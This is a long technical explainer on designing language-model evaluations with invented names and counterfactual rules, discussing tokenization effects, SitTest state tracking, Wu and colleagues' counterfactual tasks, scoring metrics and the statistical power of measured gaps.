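Many tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. To build its vocabulary, the method starts with very small pieces of text and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample. Frequent strings such as BOX therefore tend to become single tokens. NvSWxzvJb is not frequent anywhere, so the tokenizer has to assemble it from fragments, perhaps Nv, SW, xz, v, J and b. (The exact split depends on the tokenizer.)

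*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random lower-case strings of the same lengths, using the tokenizers of several openly available models. The words averaged 3.169 characters per token and the random strings 1.892. At those rates, a nine-letter English word takes about three tokens and a nine-letter random string about five.

The extra tokens add up because names recur often. In a SitTest prompt, every list of values contains the box functor ten times. The prompt has 13 of these lists, one in each question and answer for step 0 and the five worked steps, and one in the final question. The functor therefore appears 130 times, so each additional token in its name makes the prompt 130 tokens longer. In the programs that Thimmaiah and colleagues used, the rare script raised the median length from 81 to 142 tokens for the simplest set and from 9,183 to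 19,016 for the most complex.

A longer prompt may be harder to use, and a longer name gives the model more chances to misspell it. If a model copies each token correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it will write a one-token functor ten times without error in 99.0 percent of cases, but a five-token functor in only 95.1 percent. If scoring requires a perfect answer, the renamed condition will score about four points lower even though the model has tracked the boxes equally well.

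#### A control with single-token symbols

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this explanation. They first gave models programs in a small C-like language, with formal rules for executing it, and asked for the final value of every variable. Accuracy fell when they replaced the familiar symbols with Caucasian-Albanian ones. They then reran the task on GPT-4o-mini with new symbols, each of which that model's tokenizer encodes as exactly one token, and kept everything else the same. If splitting had caused the failure, accuracy should have recovered.

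| Formal rules | Step-by-step reasoning | Rare script | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-step semantics | No | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Small-step semantics | Yes | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| K semantics | No | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| K semantics | Yes | 18.1% | 16.9% |

(The two kinds of rules describe the same language. Small-step semantics divides execution into finer steps.)

Accuracy did not recover in any of the four comparisons. The same model had scored 24 percent without step-by-step reasoning and 65 percent with it when given the usual symbols and small-step rules, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The slight declines in the table are differences of two to four programs out of 162 and probably mean nothing.

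This is good evidence that long tokens did not cause the failure, at least in this model. One weakness of the control is that its scores differ from the paper's main results. There, GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step reasoning scores 27 percent (small-step) and 38 percent (K) with the rare script, compared with 21.8 and 18.1 percent in the control. The paper describes the procedures as identical, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. Using the higher figures would make the single-token symbols look worse by comparison, which still wouldn't support the idea that splitting caused the failure.

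A string usually becomes a single token because it is common, so a single-token symbol is likely to have some established use that the model may have to ignore. The control removes the splitting but may bring back some of the associations that invented tokens are supposed to avoid.

#### Where tokenization did matter

Larni and colleagues gave eight models tasks about the characters in a string, such as counting them or checking whether the string is a palindrome. Each of the five main tasks used both English words and random strings of matching length. Across these tasks and a sixth one about long texts, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Models did better on the random strings in 23 of those, although they should have done worse if unfamiliar strings were simply harder for them.

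The researchers attribute most of this to the tokenizer. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models counted characters correctly for 97.7 percent of one-token English words but only 46.2 percent of words with six or more tokens. The errors mostly involved tokens that contain several letters. Gemma4-31B, for instance, received "undeclared" as unde, cl and ared, and counted 11 letters instead of 10. The tokenizer splits random strings into shorter pieces, so each token contains fewer letters.

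The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody tested the same model on the same string split into tokens in two different ways. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and longer words are harder to count however they are split. Still, familiarity can't explain why models did better on the unfamiliar strings.

The two studies' findings are compatible because their tasks depend on different properties of a name. Counting the letters in "undeclared" requires information about the letters inside each token, whereas executing a program or keeping track of a box mainly requires recognising a name when it appears again and connecting it with its definition. Splitting names into small pieces can therefore help with counting while having hardly any effect on program execution.

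State tracking is closer to program execution, so the single-token result is more relevant. But SitTest is partly a spelling task, because each answer requires the model to write out twenty invented names correctly. GPT-4o-mini only had to interpret the replaced operators and keywords as it read the programs, and its answers listed variables and their values. The single-token control therefore provides little evidence about mistakes in copying long labels.

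#### Reducing the difference

The most direct remedy is to generate many candidates and keep those with as many tokens as the word they replace. The tester should count tokens in the actual prompt, because a tokenizer may split jqC one way after a space, as in "Open jqC-2", and another way after a bracket. In one version of their puzzles, where single letters stood for number words, Bhattacharya and colleagues instead put spaces between the letters so that the tokenizer would not join them.

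A name that matches in token count for one model may not match for another, because their tokenizers differ. Larni and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by token count, which works for any model with a public tokenizer. If the tokenizer isn't public, the tester can vary the length of the invented names and check whether scores fall as the names get longer. If scores are just as low with short names as with long ones, name length is unlikely to be the reason.

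### A checklist for choosing names

- Pick a main kind of name and a second kind with a different weakness, such as random strings and neutral nouns.
- Use only letters, and at least five of them.
- Draw new names for each instance, assign them to meanings at random, and save the seed.
- Reject duplicates, names that differ only in case, and names that contain one another.
- Reject real words, near-misses such as Atool, and anything that already appears in the prompt.
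- Search for the surviving strings online, and never reuse names from a published example.
- Count tokens in the finished prompt, match them where possible, and record them where not.
- Check some wrong answers by hand for misspelled names with correct values.

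## Changing the rules as well as the names

An invented token gives a model no learned associations to rely on. A test can also use a counterfactual condition, which keeps the familiar word but changes its rule, so that relying on the usual meaning produces wrong answers. In the two-box world, the prompt might state that OPENED(X)=True means X is not open and OPENED(X)=False means X is open. After the three steps, BOX-1 is shut and BOX-2 is open, so the right answers are True for BOX-1 and False for BOX-2.

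A tester can change the names, the rule, both or neither, which makes four versions of the test:

| | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | OPENED(BOX-1)=False, OPENED(BOX-2)=True | OPENED(BOX-1)=True, OPENED(BOX-2)=False |
| Invented names | ZEM(MIP-1)=False, ZEM(MIP-2)=True | ZEM(MIP-1)=True, ZEM(MIP-2)=False |

### Removing a habit and opposing it

Suppose that a model answers a share $h$ of the questions from habit and follows the definitions correctly for the rest. With familiar names and the usual rule it gets everything right, because habit and definition agree. With invented names it has no habit to use. If it guesses between True and False instead, half of those guesses are right. With familiar names and the reversed rule, every answer from habit is wrong. The three scores are

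$$1, \qquad 1-\frac{h}{2}, \qquad 1-h.$$

For $h = 0.4$ they come to 100, 80 and 60 percent. Reversing the rule lowers this model's accuracy twice as much as renaming does, so it can reveal a weaker habit than renaming can. It also makes errors easier to interpret when a question has many possible answers, because the tester can check whether the wrong answer is the one the usual rule would have given. A wrong answer in the renamed condition could have many causes, including a misspelled name.

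A reversed rule makes the task harder because the model has to set the old meaning aside as well as apply the new one. It might make mistakes when OPENED means "not open" even if it tracks boxes perfectly well when the rule doesn't contradict the name. Replacing the word with an invented token avoids that conflict. Using an invented token with the reversed rule therefore helps show whether a low score comes from the word's old meaning or from the difficulty of handling a negation.

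### Tasks in altered worlds

Wu, Qiu and colleagues set out a general framework for such tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They treat a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under a world $w$. The world is the set of conditions assumed in the task, such as the number base in arithmetic. The default world contains the conditions that hold in most examples of the task in ordinary text. A counterfactual world changes one or more of these conditions but keeps the general procedure the same.

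The prompt has one part for the task and its input and another for the world. The model's answer is the output that it considers most likely given both:

$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f,x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big).$$

The tester runs the model in both worlds and compares the scores. If the task is equally hard in each, a lower score in the counterfactual world suggests that the model relied on the default conditions.

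In state tracking, the world includes the rule $u$ for how actions change the state and the definitions $D$ for reporting it. Reversing the meaning of True changes only $D$, so a model can track the boxes as usual and flip each value at the end. A rule such as "opening a box shuts the box to its left" changes $u$, and the model has to apply it at every step.

Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks: addition, running programs, writing programs, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, logic, placing objects in a room, drawing, guitar and ukulele chords, melodies, chess openings and the card game SET. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Each model usually did worse in the counterfactual worlds, often by a wide margin.

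#### Base-9 addition

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In 27 + 35, the right column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three, so it leaves 3 and carries 1. The left column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. Someone who forgets the rule and adds in base 10 gets 62.

Wu and colleagues used 1,000 two-digit sums per base. For the other bases they left out sums such as 12 + 34, which gives 46 in base 9 as well as in base 10, because a model could answer them correctly while ignoring the rule. As a result, every base-9 sum involves a carry, while some base-10 sums do not. The extra carries can't explain much of the difference for GPT-4, which got every base-10 sum right when it answered directly and 98.2 percent right when it reasoned step by step.

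#### Counting from one

The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so `[4, 88][1]` is 88. Wu and colleagues invented a language called ThonPy, which is the same except that it numbers items from 1, so `[4, 88][1]` is 4. Real languages such as MATLAB and R also count from 1.

The models read short programs from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and predicted their output. Wu and colleagues kept 113 test cases in which the two languages give different results. They also removed each program's description and renamed the program `function`, because the old description would have been wrong under the new rule.

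The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step. PaLM-2 could not produce long enough answers for the programming task. The "check" columns show results from an easier test of the new rule.

| Model | Base 10 | Base 9 | Base-9 check | Python | ThonPy | ThonPy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 | 77.0 | 54.0 | 10.6 | 25.9 |
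| Claude | 98.7 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 36.3 | 6.2 | 37.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 53.5 | – | – | – |

GPT-4's gap was 59.6 points for addition and 48.7 points for running programs. Without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 23.4 percent in base 9 and 18.6 percent in ThonPy. The gap was similar for writing programs. On 53 problems where the usual solution fails in ThonPy, GPT-4's first attempt was right 82.5 percent of the time in Python and 40.5 percent in ThonPy.

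### Checking that the model took in the new rule

A model may fail in a counterfactual world because it missed or ignored the sentence that describes it. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer still depends on the new rule. For ThonPy, they used expressions such as `"qrstu"[4]`, which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. For addition, the model had to give the next number in a given base, for example 20 after 18 in base 9.

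GPT-4 passed about nine in ten checks in both tasks. It had learned the new rules, so its low scores on the main tasks suggest trouble applying them. GPT-3.5 passed 94.1 percent of the programming checks in Python but only 25.9 percent in ThonPy, so its 10.6 percent on the main task doesn't show whether it could run a program under a rule it had learned.

Wu and colleagues argue that even a failed check is informative, since a model that passes it only under the usual rule depends on that rule. They also regard a drop from near-perfect to near-zero performance as strong evidence even when the model fails the check. The first argument is sound, but it makes the result evidence about whether the model can read a new rule, when the tester wanted to know whether it can apply one over many steps.

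The arithmetic check also has a weakness, because a model can answer half of its 200 questions in each base correctly while ignoring the rule. These questions start from a number that ends in 0, and in base 9 the number after 20 is 21, just as in base 10. The other half start from a number that ends in the highest digit. A model that ignores the rule therefore gets about 50 percent, close to the scores of Claude (47.5) and PaLM-2 (53.5). To score 90 percent, GPT-4 must have answered at least 80 percent of the harder half correctly, which is still twice its score on addition.

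A check for the reversed boxes can avoid this problem. The prompt gives the new definition and the fact that BOX-1 is open, and the model has to fill in OPENED(BOX-1)=?. No actions are involved, and a model that uses the usual meaning of True always gets the wrong answer.

### Common variants are easier

Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but programmers use bases 8 and 16 far more often. When answering directly, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8 and 63.0 percent in base 16, compared with 23.4 percent in base 9 and 38.4 percent in base 11.

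In the task about placing objects in a room, PaLM-2 scored 95 percent with north and south swapped, compared with 84 percent under the supposed default. Wu and colleagues suggest that the swapped version was familiar too, because some charting software draws its vertical axis the other way up. A changed rule is therefore less counterfactual the more common it is, and a model may know a common alternative nearly as well as the default.

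Default and counterfactual scores also tend to rise and fall together. When GPT-4 had to complete a set in the card game SET with one card missing, it succeeded in 100 percent of cases under the default rules and 61 percent under the counterfactual ones. Its scores fell to 24 and 6 percent with two cards missing, and to 15 and 3 percent with three. Models that did well under default conditions also tended to do well under counterfactual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks remain useful and that "reasoning" and "reciting" lie on a continuum.

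Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt corrected most of GPT-4's original failure in base 9. It reached 88.4 percent in base 9 and 99.9 percent in base 10, which narrowed the gap to 11.5 points. Because the size of the gap depends on the number of worked examples, a tester should use the same number in both conditions and report it.

### Switching True and False in SitTest

Yang and Ettinger applied the same idea to state tracking. In one version of SitTest, they switched the truth values, so that OPENED(BOX-3)=False means the box has been opened. In another, they negated the English gloss, so that OPENED(BOX-3)=True means the box "has Not been opened". They ran both versions with familiar and with invented names.

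They scored ChatGPT's answers by State-EM, the share of individual values that are right, and Step-EM, the share of steps at which all 20 values are right.

A model that tracked every box perfectly but ignored the reversal would get every value wrong, for a State-EM of 0 percent. Guessing each value at random would average 50 percent. With familiar names and switched truth values, ChatGPT's State-EM was between 69 and 79 percent, depending on the number of worked steps. Yang and Ettinger take this as a sign that it could use the new rule to some extent.

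That is probably right, but 50 percent is a low baseline. The worked steps already show the answers in reversed form, and a model could repeat the last of them. With two worked steps, an average of 4.5 further steps follow, which change nine of the 20 values, so repetition gets 55 percent right. With five worked steps, it gets 70 percent. ChatGPT scored 72 and 79 percent in those settings. Its Step-EM fell from 22 to 6 percent with two worked steps and from 36 to 2 percent with five.

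The results become clearer when the names vary as well. These are the State-EM scores with two worked steps:

| Names replaced | Usual meaning | True and False switched | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 72% | 20 |
| Functors | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| Argument labels | 95% | 71% | 24 |
| Functors and labels | 92% | 85% | 7 |

Under the usual meaning, renaming made hardly any difference. When the meaning was switched, ChatGPT's score fell by 20 points or more with OPENED, but by 5 to 7 points with an invented functor such as NvSWxzvJb. So the English meaning of OPENED did influence ChatGPT, which renaming alone would not have revealed. Renaming the boxes and keys did not reduce the drop. With five worked steps, the score fell by 16 and 15 points with OPENED and by 7 points both times with an invented functor.

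The smaller fall with invented functors needs another explanation, since NvSWxzvJb has no old meaning for the new rules to contradict. ChatGPT may have associated True with things that have happened, regardless of the functor, or it may have had trouble with the negation itself.

The negated wording gave a similar result. With two worked steps, State-EM fell by 15 points with familiar names and by 3 points when both functors and labels were new.

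The Step-EM results are less consistent. With switched truth values and fully invented names, Step-EM stayed at 19 percent with two worked steps but fell from 52 to 12 percent with five, a larger drop than with familiar names. Each setting had only 50 sequences and many scores were near zero, so any one of these differences is weak evidence.

Luck can also inflate State-EM scores. When Yang and Ettinger followed the values from step to step, they found that ChatGPT sometimes corrected a wrong value even though the step had not mentioned that box or key. These corrections became more common under reversed instructions, so some of the apparent success with the new rule is noise.

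### A dispute about altered alphabets

A changed rule can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to habit. A dispute about letter puzzles centred on this possibility. In one such puzzle, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, moving the last letter on by one.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested GPT-3 on these and other analogies. GPT-3 beat the average human participant on most types of letter puzzle. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) tried a scrambled alphabet with larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did badly.

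In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and printed the new alphabet in the prompt. In one of their alphabets, b and u are swapped, so b follows t. The answer to the puzzle "a u c d becomes a u c e, so what does q r s t become?" is then q r s b, whereas the usual alphabet would give q r s u.

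They also made alphabets from non-letter symbols and listed the symbols in order. The study therefore contains both kinds of control, since the reordered alphabets conflict with what a model knows about letter order and the symbol alphabets prevent it from using that knowledge.

People solved 75.3 percent of all the puzzles, GPT-3 48.8 percent, GPT-4 45.2 percent and GPT-3.5 35.0 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with reordered letters and worse still with symbols. When Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99 percent of the time and the previous letter at least 93 percent. They concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making.

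In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered puzzles also test counting. To see how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out their positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. With the normal alphabet, a model can rely on the order it already knows.

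Webb and colleagues gave a later version of GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the positions of letters, and it did about as well as people. The same model without code did significantly worse. They concluded that the failures came from "a specific difficulty with counting" and not from a general inability to solve analogies.

The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the use of code. The prompt without code told the model to give only the answer. With code, the model usually reasoned at length before answering, which could have helped by itself. The counting explanation also fits some puzzles better than others. Moving one letter along the alphabet requires only finding the next letter, which GPT-4 could nearly always do in the comprehension check. Puzzles with letters two places apart involve more counting.

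Even so, the reply undermines the broader claim. GPT-4 solved analogies in a scrambled alphabet once it had better tools, so its low scores without them don't show that it can't solve such analogies.

#### When symbols made no difference

In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) added puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of digits. When they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, from 81.0 to 79.2 percent. When they kept the digits but moved the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 47.7 percent. People scored 71.5 percent on the original puzzles and 77.1 percent with the blank moved.

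This looks odd beside the letter puzzles, where symbols hurt performance the most. A likely reason is that only the letter puzzles depend on order. Lewis and Mitchell replaced digits only in puzzles where the digits' order didn't matter, so the solver just had to recognise which symbols were the same. When symbols replace the alphabet, the solver still needs the order but has to look it up.

In a state-tracking test, labels such as BOX-2 work like the digits in these grids, while functors such as OPENED are closer to the letters, because the model has to look up what an invented functor means. The grid puzzles also show that invented names can't replace other changes to a test, because a model that copes with new symbols may still depend on the usual layout.

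### Keeping the difficulty equal

Wu and colleagues tried to make their default and counterfactual tasks equally hard, but they acknowledge that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 has one more digit symbol than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. A musician asked to name a note from a familiar tune in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

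Some differences between the conditions are easy to remove. Lewis and Mitchell printed the alphabet in the prompt even when it was the normal one, so that both prompts had the same layout and length.

If the altered task needs an additional skill, the tester can measure that skill alone. For altered alphabets, the tester might give the model two letters and ask how far apart they are. A poor result would support the counting explanation. The tester can also provide help with the skill in both conditions, for instance by numbering the letters in every printed alphabet.

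If people also do worse in the altered condition, it is probably harder for reasons that don't depend on a model's training. In Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, people maintained their scores with symbol alphabets on the simplest puzzles but did much worse on a more difficult set, so a model's low score on that set is weak evidence that it relies on habit. Equal human scores in both conditions are less conclusive, because some tasks that are easy for people, such as locating a letter in a short list, may be hard for a model.

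For a reversed state-tracking test, the version with invented names can serve as the control. Write $A$ for the score, with F or I for familiar or invented names and U or R for the usual or reversed rule. The part of the fall that depends on the familiar names is

$$(A_{FU} - A_{FR}) - (A_{IU} - A_{IR}).$$

For SitTest with two worked steps and switched truth values, this difference is $(92 - 72) - (92 - 85) = 13$ points. The subtraction removes the effect of the negation if that effect is the same for both kinds of name. It works poorly when scores are close to 0 or 100 percent, because scores near 0 can't fall much and scores near 100 can't rise much.

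A simpler control is to replace True and False with neutral values such as P and Q. One version defines P as "open" and Q as "not open", and another does the reverse. Neither version contradicts anything the model has learned about truth values. If the model's score falls when True means "not open" but stays the same when P means "not open", negation alone can't explain the drop.

### Reasoning models

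All the experiments described so far used models from before reasoning models became common. Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer, which should help with unfamiliar rules. More recent tests suggest that it does, but they don't give new figures for the gaps that Wu and colleagues measured.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* shows the likely reason for an improvement in arithmetic. The 2026 paper reuses the addition prompt from Wu and colleagues in bases 7 and 12. In one example, the model has to add 66 and 50 in base 7. It converts them to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146, which is right. It can thus reach the answer through arithmetic that it knows well. (Wu and colleagues expected a return to the familiar version mainly where the change is superficial, as when one word replaces another.)

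*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used programs to compare two kinds of what-if question. In the easier kind, the model predicts the result after a stated change. In the harder kind, it must first use an observed result to work out something hidden, then make the prediction. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on the easier kind but scored below half on the harder one. The easier kind is closer to state tracking with a stated rule, where the model only has to work forwards. The comparison is still indirect, because the questions change a condition in a program rather than the rules of the programming language.

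The closest repetition is by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, who included arithmetic in different bases and the running of programs under changed rules. They scored the final answers with F1, a measure of how well an answer matches the reference:

| Model | Number bases | Running programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 71.5 |
| o4-mini-high | 80.9 | 66.5 |
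| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 49.4 |

These scores are well above GPT-4's in base 9 and ThonPy, but the comparison is rough. Yang and colleagues supplied a diagram of causes and effects and had the models infer an intermediate result as well as the final one, and this format may have caused some of the errors. Yang and colleagues also give no scores for the same tasks under the usual rules, so nobody can calculate the difference.

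Open-ended questions remain difficult for more recent models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested them on questions that require a long account of what would follow from a changed premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.62 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The benchmark also measured "premise drift", which was 14.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 30.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It again has no matching questions with an unchanged premise, and an essay gives a model many more chances to go wrong than a list of True and False values.

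## Scoring the two versions and measuring the gap

Yang and Ettinger score single values with State-EM and whole steps with Step-EM, where EM stands for exact match. The same answers can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, so the choice of measure affects how large the gap appears.

Their illustration has two boxes and two keys, which makes four values:

| Value | Right answer | Model's answer |
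|---|---|---|
| NvSWxzvJb(jqC-0) | True | True |
| B(bsS-0) | False | True |
| NvSWxzvJb(jqC-1) | False | False |
| B(bsS-1) | False | False |

Three of the four values are right, so State-EM is 75 percent. Step-EM is 0 because one wrong value makes the whole step wrong. For a test with $N$ scored steps and $m$ values at each, let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets value $j$ at step $i$ right and 0 otherwise. Then

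$$\text{State-EM} = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}, \qquad \text{Step-EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} c_{ij}.$$

In the main SitTest experiments, ChatGPT answers once per sequence, after the last step, so Step-EM is the share of sequences with a fully correct final answer.

A value that the model leaves out counts as wrong under both measures. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, never scored above 32 percent State-EM, although random guessing would average 50. Yang and Ettinger found its answers hard to parse and often incomplete, which probably explains the low score. A tester should therefore report how many answers were readable in each version. Otherwise, a formatting problem with invented names may be mistaken for a failure to track state.

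### How a small difference becomes a large gap

If a model gets each of 20 values right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a whole step right with probability $p^{20}$. For $p = 0.95$ that is 36 percent, and for $p = 0.92$ it is 19 percent.

ChatGPT's scores under normal instructions come close to this rule. Each cell gives Step-EM first and State-EM second, in percent:

| Names replaced | Two worked steps | Three worked steps | Five worked steps |
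|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 / 92 | 34 / 93 | 36 / 95 |
| Functors | 14 / 90 | 20 / 93 | 30 / 94 |
| Argument labels | 44 / 95 | 30 / 94 | 74 / 98 |
| Functors and labels | 19 / 92 | 22 / 93 | 52 / 96 |

In eight of the twelve cells, Step-EM is within four points of State-EM to the 20th power. In the other four, it is 7 to 11 points higher, as one would expect if some sequences contain several mistakes and others none.

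When State-EM is around 95 percent, each one-point change corresponds to a change of about eight points in Step-EM. With five worked steps, replacing all the names raised State-EM from 95 to 96 percent and Step-EM from 36 to 52 percent. Someone who saw only the Step-EM scores would think that renaming had greatly affected the model, when it had changed about one value in a hundred.

Step-EM also depends on the number of values in the world. A model that gets each value right 95 percent of the time gets 81 percent of steps right with four values and 13 percent with forty. Scores from worlds of different sizes are therefore not comparable, though taking the $m$-th root of a score roughly converts it back to accuracy per value. With 20 values, scores of 36 and 52 percent convert to 95.0 and 96.8 percent per value.

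Step-EM is the better measure for someone whose software breaks if any field is wrong. State-EM is easier to interpret as a measure of how much renaming affects the model's handling of each value, but it needs a baseline.

### Scores that need no tracking

The previous section used baselines of 55 and 70 percent for a model that just repeats the last worked answer. They rest on a few assumptions. After $k$ worked steps, the prompt adds $n$ further steps, where $n$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $10-k$. Each step permanently changes two values that no earlier step has changed, and the model copies the last worked answer without mistakes. It then gets $2n$ of the 20 values wrong. Since $n$ averages $(11-k)/2$, the expected score is

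$$\text{State-EM} = 1 - \frac{11-k}{20},$$

which gives 55, 60 and 70 percent for two, three and five worked steps. Step-EM is 0 in every case, because at least one further step always follows. Yang and Ettinger included Step-EM partly to prevent copying from earning a high score.

A model that knew the state before the last step and copied it unchanged would have a State-EM of 90 percent. ChatGPT got the same score in one cell of the table, but its Step-EM there was 14 percent. Copying never gets a full step right, so ChatGPT was doing something else.

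Step-EM also has a weakness. A model that always writes True gets a sequence completely right if it reaches the tenth step, because every box is open by then. This happens in one of eight sequences with two worked steps, one of seven with three and one of five with five, giving Step-EM scores of 12.5, 14 and 20 percent. These figures assume that step 0 is not one of the worked steps; if it is, no sequence reaches the tenth step and the score is 0. With invented functors, ChatGPT's Step-EM was hardly better than this, at 14 percent with two worked steps and 20 percent with three. But its State-EM scores of 90 and 93 percent show that it wasn't just writing True everywhere, which would have scored only 65 and 70 percent. It is therefore useful to report both measures and to stop the sequences before every box is open.

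A tester can also score the values that have changed since the last worked answer separately from those that haven't. A model that just copies that answer will get 0 percent of the changed values right and 100 percent of the unchanged ones, whatever the proportion of each.

The choice of questions matters just as much. Rezaee and colleagues tested whether models could track people swapping places in a line. They expected five people to be harder to track than three, but scores did not fall. With more people, a random question was more likely to be about two people whose relative order was the same as at the start, so a model could answer from the initial state. The researchers then wrote a version with questions only about pairs whose order had changed.

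Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem with piles of coins in *LEAPS*, a benchmark for long inputs. At first each pile was as likely to gain a coin as to lose one, so gains and losses mostly cancelled out and the starting number was a very good guess for the final one. They then gave each pile its own probability of gaining a coin, which makes the totals drift further. Even after this change, the four models they examined more closely scored around 60 percent on inputs of about 128,000 tokens, which was worse than repeating the starting numbers.

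### Functors and labels separately

With five worked steps, the four Step-EM scores from SitTest form a two-by-two table:

| | Familiar labels | Invented labels | Change from renaming labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar functors | 36 | 74 | +38 |
| Invented functors | 30 | 52 | +22 |
| Change from renaming functors | −6 | −22 | |

Renaming the functors lowered the score by 6 points when the labels were familiar and by 22 when they were invented, an average effect of −14. Renaming the labels raised it by 38 and 22 points, an average of +30. The same arithmetic for the other settings gives:

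| Worked steps | Average effect of functors | Average effect of labels | Both renamed, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −16.5 | +13.5 | −3 |
| Three | −11 | −1 | −12 |
| Five | −14 | +30 | +16 |

The functor effect is negative every time, as are all six individual comparisons behind it. The label effect ranges from nothing to very large. The last column shows what a tester would measure by running only the two extreme versions. With two worked steps, a loss from the functors and a gain from the labels almost cancel out, so the tester could wrongly conclude that names hardly matter.

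An obvious suspicion is that ChatGPT had trouble copying long random strings. But the labels are random strings too, and each answer contains as many box and key labels as functors. If copying were the main problem, inventing the labels should have lowered scores as well. It seems more likely that the functors cost something because of their meaning. ChatGPT could no longer rely on what OPENED usually means and had to connect NvSWxzvJb with its gloss. (It remains possible that the invented labels were also hard to copy but helped in some other way that made up for it.)

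Yang and Ettinger observed that ChatGPT more often did better with invented names than with familiar ones. They suggest that invented names may make the model rely less on unhelpful patterns from pretraining and more on the prompt. Step-EM was higher with fully invented names than with fully familiar ones in seven of nine settings, but six of those seven had reversed instructions, where the familiar words point to the wrong answer. Under normal instructions, Step-EM was higher with invented names in only one of three settings.

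Their explanation also doesn't account for the different effects of replacing functors and labels. OPENED carries much more meaning than BOX-3, so if bad habits were the problem, replacing the functors should have helped most. Perhaps jqC-3 and bsS-2 are easier to tell apart than BOX-3 and KEY-2, or stand out more from the surrounding English. Yang and Ettinger consider an explanation similar to the second for another experiment, in which they added an irrelevant sentence of ordinary English to each step. Repeating the test with neutral nouns as labels would help, since these are new to the task but don't look strange.

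The extra-sentence experiment also suggests that the scores may be noisy. With fully invented names and two worked steps, adding irrelevant sentences raised Step-EM from 19 to 34 percent. It is hard to see why they would help, and this 15-point increase is about as large as several of the effects above.

### How many sequences a gap needs

Each cell of the SitTest table comes from 50 sequences. For two independent groups of $n$ sequences with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

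$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For scores of 36 and 52 percent with $n = 50$, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.48/50}$, or about 10 points. The observed difference of 16 points is 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +35 points, so the data are compatible with renaming having no effect or nearly doubling the score.

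How many sequences would have settled it? If the true difference is 16 points, and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold, each cell needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.48}{0.16^2} \approx 147$$

sequences. With 50, the chance is only about 37 percent. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, smaller gaps are expensive: 8 points take nearly 600 sequences per cell and 5 points about 1,500.

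(Even 50 may be too generous. The table has a Step-EM of 19 percent, which would be nine and a half sequences out of 50, so that cell must rest on a slightly different number of usable answers.)

Pooling the cells gives a more precise estimate. The functor effect averages −14 points over the three settings, with a standard error of 3.6 if all twelve cells are independent, which is hard to attribute to chance. The label effects of −1 and +30 points differ by more than three standard errors, so that difference is probably real too, although nobody has explained it.

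#### Comparing the same sequence with itself

These calculations treat the two versions as separate samples. The generator should write each sequence in both versions so that the tester can compare them pair by pair. Some sequences are hard whatever names they use, and a paired test keeps this shared difficulty from adding noise to the comparison.

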